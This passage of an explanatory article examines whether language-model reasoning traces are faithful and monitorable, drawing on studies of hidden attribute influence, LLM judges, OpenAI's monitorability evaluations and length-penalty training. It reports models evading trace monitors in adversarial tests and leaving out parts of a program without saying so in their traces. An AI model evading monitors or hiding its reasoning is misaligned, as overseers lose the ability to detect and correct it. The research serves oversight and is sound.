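Bürger and colleagues also tested how these attributes affected the answer. They took traces written without the attribute and added it to the prompt once the model had settled on an answer. This had only about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry, so the attributes had worked mostly by changing what the model wrote before it reached its answer.

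This case is difficult for anyone reading a single trace. The influence passes through the text, much as it must under Jia and colleagues' completeness requirement, but it isn't stated there. Each step may look medically reasonable. The effect of the patient's sex shows only in a comparison with traces for the same patient without that attribute, so even a perfect summary of one trace couldn't reveal it.

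The method measures how often an attribute matters across many answers, so it can't identify which individual answers the attribute affected. It also doesn't penalise false disclosures, so a model that claimed all 22 attributes were influential would get a perfect score. The tasks were harmless, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters.

Bürger and colleagues expect traces to reveal more when the model must devote many consecutive steps to the property the monitor is looking for. They think one earlier experiment, which found perfect or nearly perfect monitoring, very likely met this condition. By contrast, a patient's sex can affect a diagnosis without requiring any such steps.

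Even the steps a trace contains can be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often come with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. If a compressor corrected that reasoning without marking the change, the mathematics would improve, but the rationale would be a less accurate record of what the model wrote.

### Faithful or monitorable?

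A monitor can work without a perfect record of the computation if it has enough evidence to detect the target behaviour and interprets that evidence correctly. Li and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test faithfulness and monitorability separately.

In one study, models analysed computer code for security flaws, and three OpenAI models judged the analyses. The judges received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, but often got the verdict wrong. For one model's analyses, they chose the right label out of "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect" in 42 percent of the test cases, while always choosing "correct" would have been right in 53 percent.

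In one case, the model claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The flaw didn't exist, because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, but the judges accepted the claim. Two people given the same material agreed with each other much more often than the judges agreed with either of them, so the judges' poor performance doesn't show that the traces were unfaithful.

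Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the reasoning was connected to the answers. When they suppressed an internal signal associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. The difference is modest, and they don't claim it proves the traces are faithful.

Their other study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly classified all 22 cases in a test of whether an expert's supposed opinion had changed a model's answer. But it could have done so from the final answer alone, without reading the trace, because the model chose the expert's wrong option in every changed case and the correct option in the others. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect inside the model failed, although the effect may have been spread too widely for those methods to isolate.

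### The case for reading traces anyway

Young cites an argument by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a trace can be informative even when it isn't faithful. Similarly, a fraud investigator can learn a lot from a company's emails without assuming that they record every motive.

OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, which consist of 13 tests covering 24 environments, support this view. In some tests, a monitor has to tell why a model's behaviour changed. In others, it has to identify which method the model used or whether its output had a property such as cheating. In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with traces than with only the model's actions and final outputs. The exceptions included a test of whether models were trying to please the user, on which monitors did badly.

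The researchers also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. These questions helped monitors more when they could read the new trace the model wrote in response than when they saw only its reply. OpenAI concludes that models disclose more in their traces than in their answers to users. A short explanation may therefore omit information that the model would write in a new trace.

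A company ran these tests mostly on its own models, and newer models may behave differently. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two large training runs hadn't noticeably reduced monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's report of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter outputs can't fully explain the decrease. We can't tell from the decline whether larger training runs caused it.

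OpenAI also found that models in Astra's class could evade its trace monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when researchers told them to try. It found no evidence that they hid reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be limited mainly to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better while giving its monitors less evidence, which makes the remaining violations harder to find.

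### Training models to reason briefly

Developers can save money by training models to write shorter traces. Unlike a summary of a finished trace, a trace written this way has no fuller version to go back to.

OpenAI says that limiting the length of a model's reasoning during training could make it harder to monitor, because the model then has an incentive to write down less of its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning at length could also nearly match a larger model reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. Running the smaller model this way costs more, a kind of sacrifice that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

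A two-week research project in 2026 instead found a benefit from length penalties. The researchers trained two small models on mathematics and reduced the reward for long correct answers. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. When models switched to the hinted option, those trained with stronger penalties more often gave the hint as a reason in their traces. Trace length didn't fully explain this, because these models also disclosed the hint more often when the researchers compared traces of the same length.

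The result depends on what counts as disclosure. Earlier research searched traces for words such as "professor" and found fewer mentions after training with length penalties. The project largely reproduced that decline with a similar rule. Its own stricter rule counted a trace as disclosure only if the hint served as a reason for the answer.

The same project found a side effect in one model trained to be brief. It began to leave out unchanged parts of a program it was supposed to return in full, and this decision didn't appear in its trace. So a model can become more open about hints and still not disclose other shortcuts.

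Other evidence is also mixed. The models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained to be brief mostly remained monitorable, and *Lie to Me* reports no consistent relationship between trace length and faithfulness across its 12 models. A short trace can easily mention a single hint, so hint tests may miss the harm that length penalties do when a monitor has to follow a long plan.

### What a short rationale can support

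A short rationale is most useful for checking an argument. If it gives true facts and valid steps, a reader can conclude that the answer is well supported, even if the model found it by other means. Stronger claims need other evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed besides the rationale |
|---|---|
| These reasons support the answer | The question and the facts in the source |
| The model wrote this reason in its trace | The trace, or a checked quotation from it |
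| This factor influenced the answer | Answers with and without the factor |
| No other factor influenced the answer | Tests of every other factor that might matter |

A mention of a suspicious factor is a good reason to investigate, although the model may have considered the factor and rejected it. The absence of a mention is usually much weaker evidence that the factor had no influence, and its strength depends on how often the rationale would have mentioned the factor if it had mattered.

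Suppose a hint influences half of a model's answers, and the text never mentions it when it had no influence. If the text mentions it in a share m of the influenced cases, then the chance that the hint influenced an answer whose text doesn't mention it is

(1 − m) / (2 − m)

Young found hint-related words in 87.8 percent of the traces and 32.8 percent of the answers. At those rates, a missing mention lowers the chance that the hint influenced the answer from 50 percent to about 11 percent for a trace, but only to about 40 percent for an answer. For the patient's sex in the thyroid test, the mention rate m was close to zero, so the chance would stay near 50 percent. False mentions, which name a cue that had no influence, would make a missing mention even less informative.

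The reader of a rationale rarely knows m for the factor they care about. The model may mention an obvious hint in the prompt many times but a subtle bias almost never. The head of purchasing can learn more about the influence of the finance director's email by having the model decide several times with the email in the folder and several times without it. If the model recommends cancelling much less often without the email, the email mattered, even if no rationale mentioned it.
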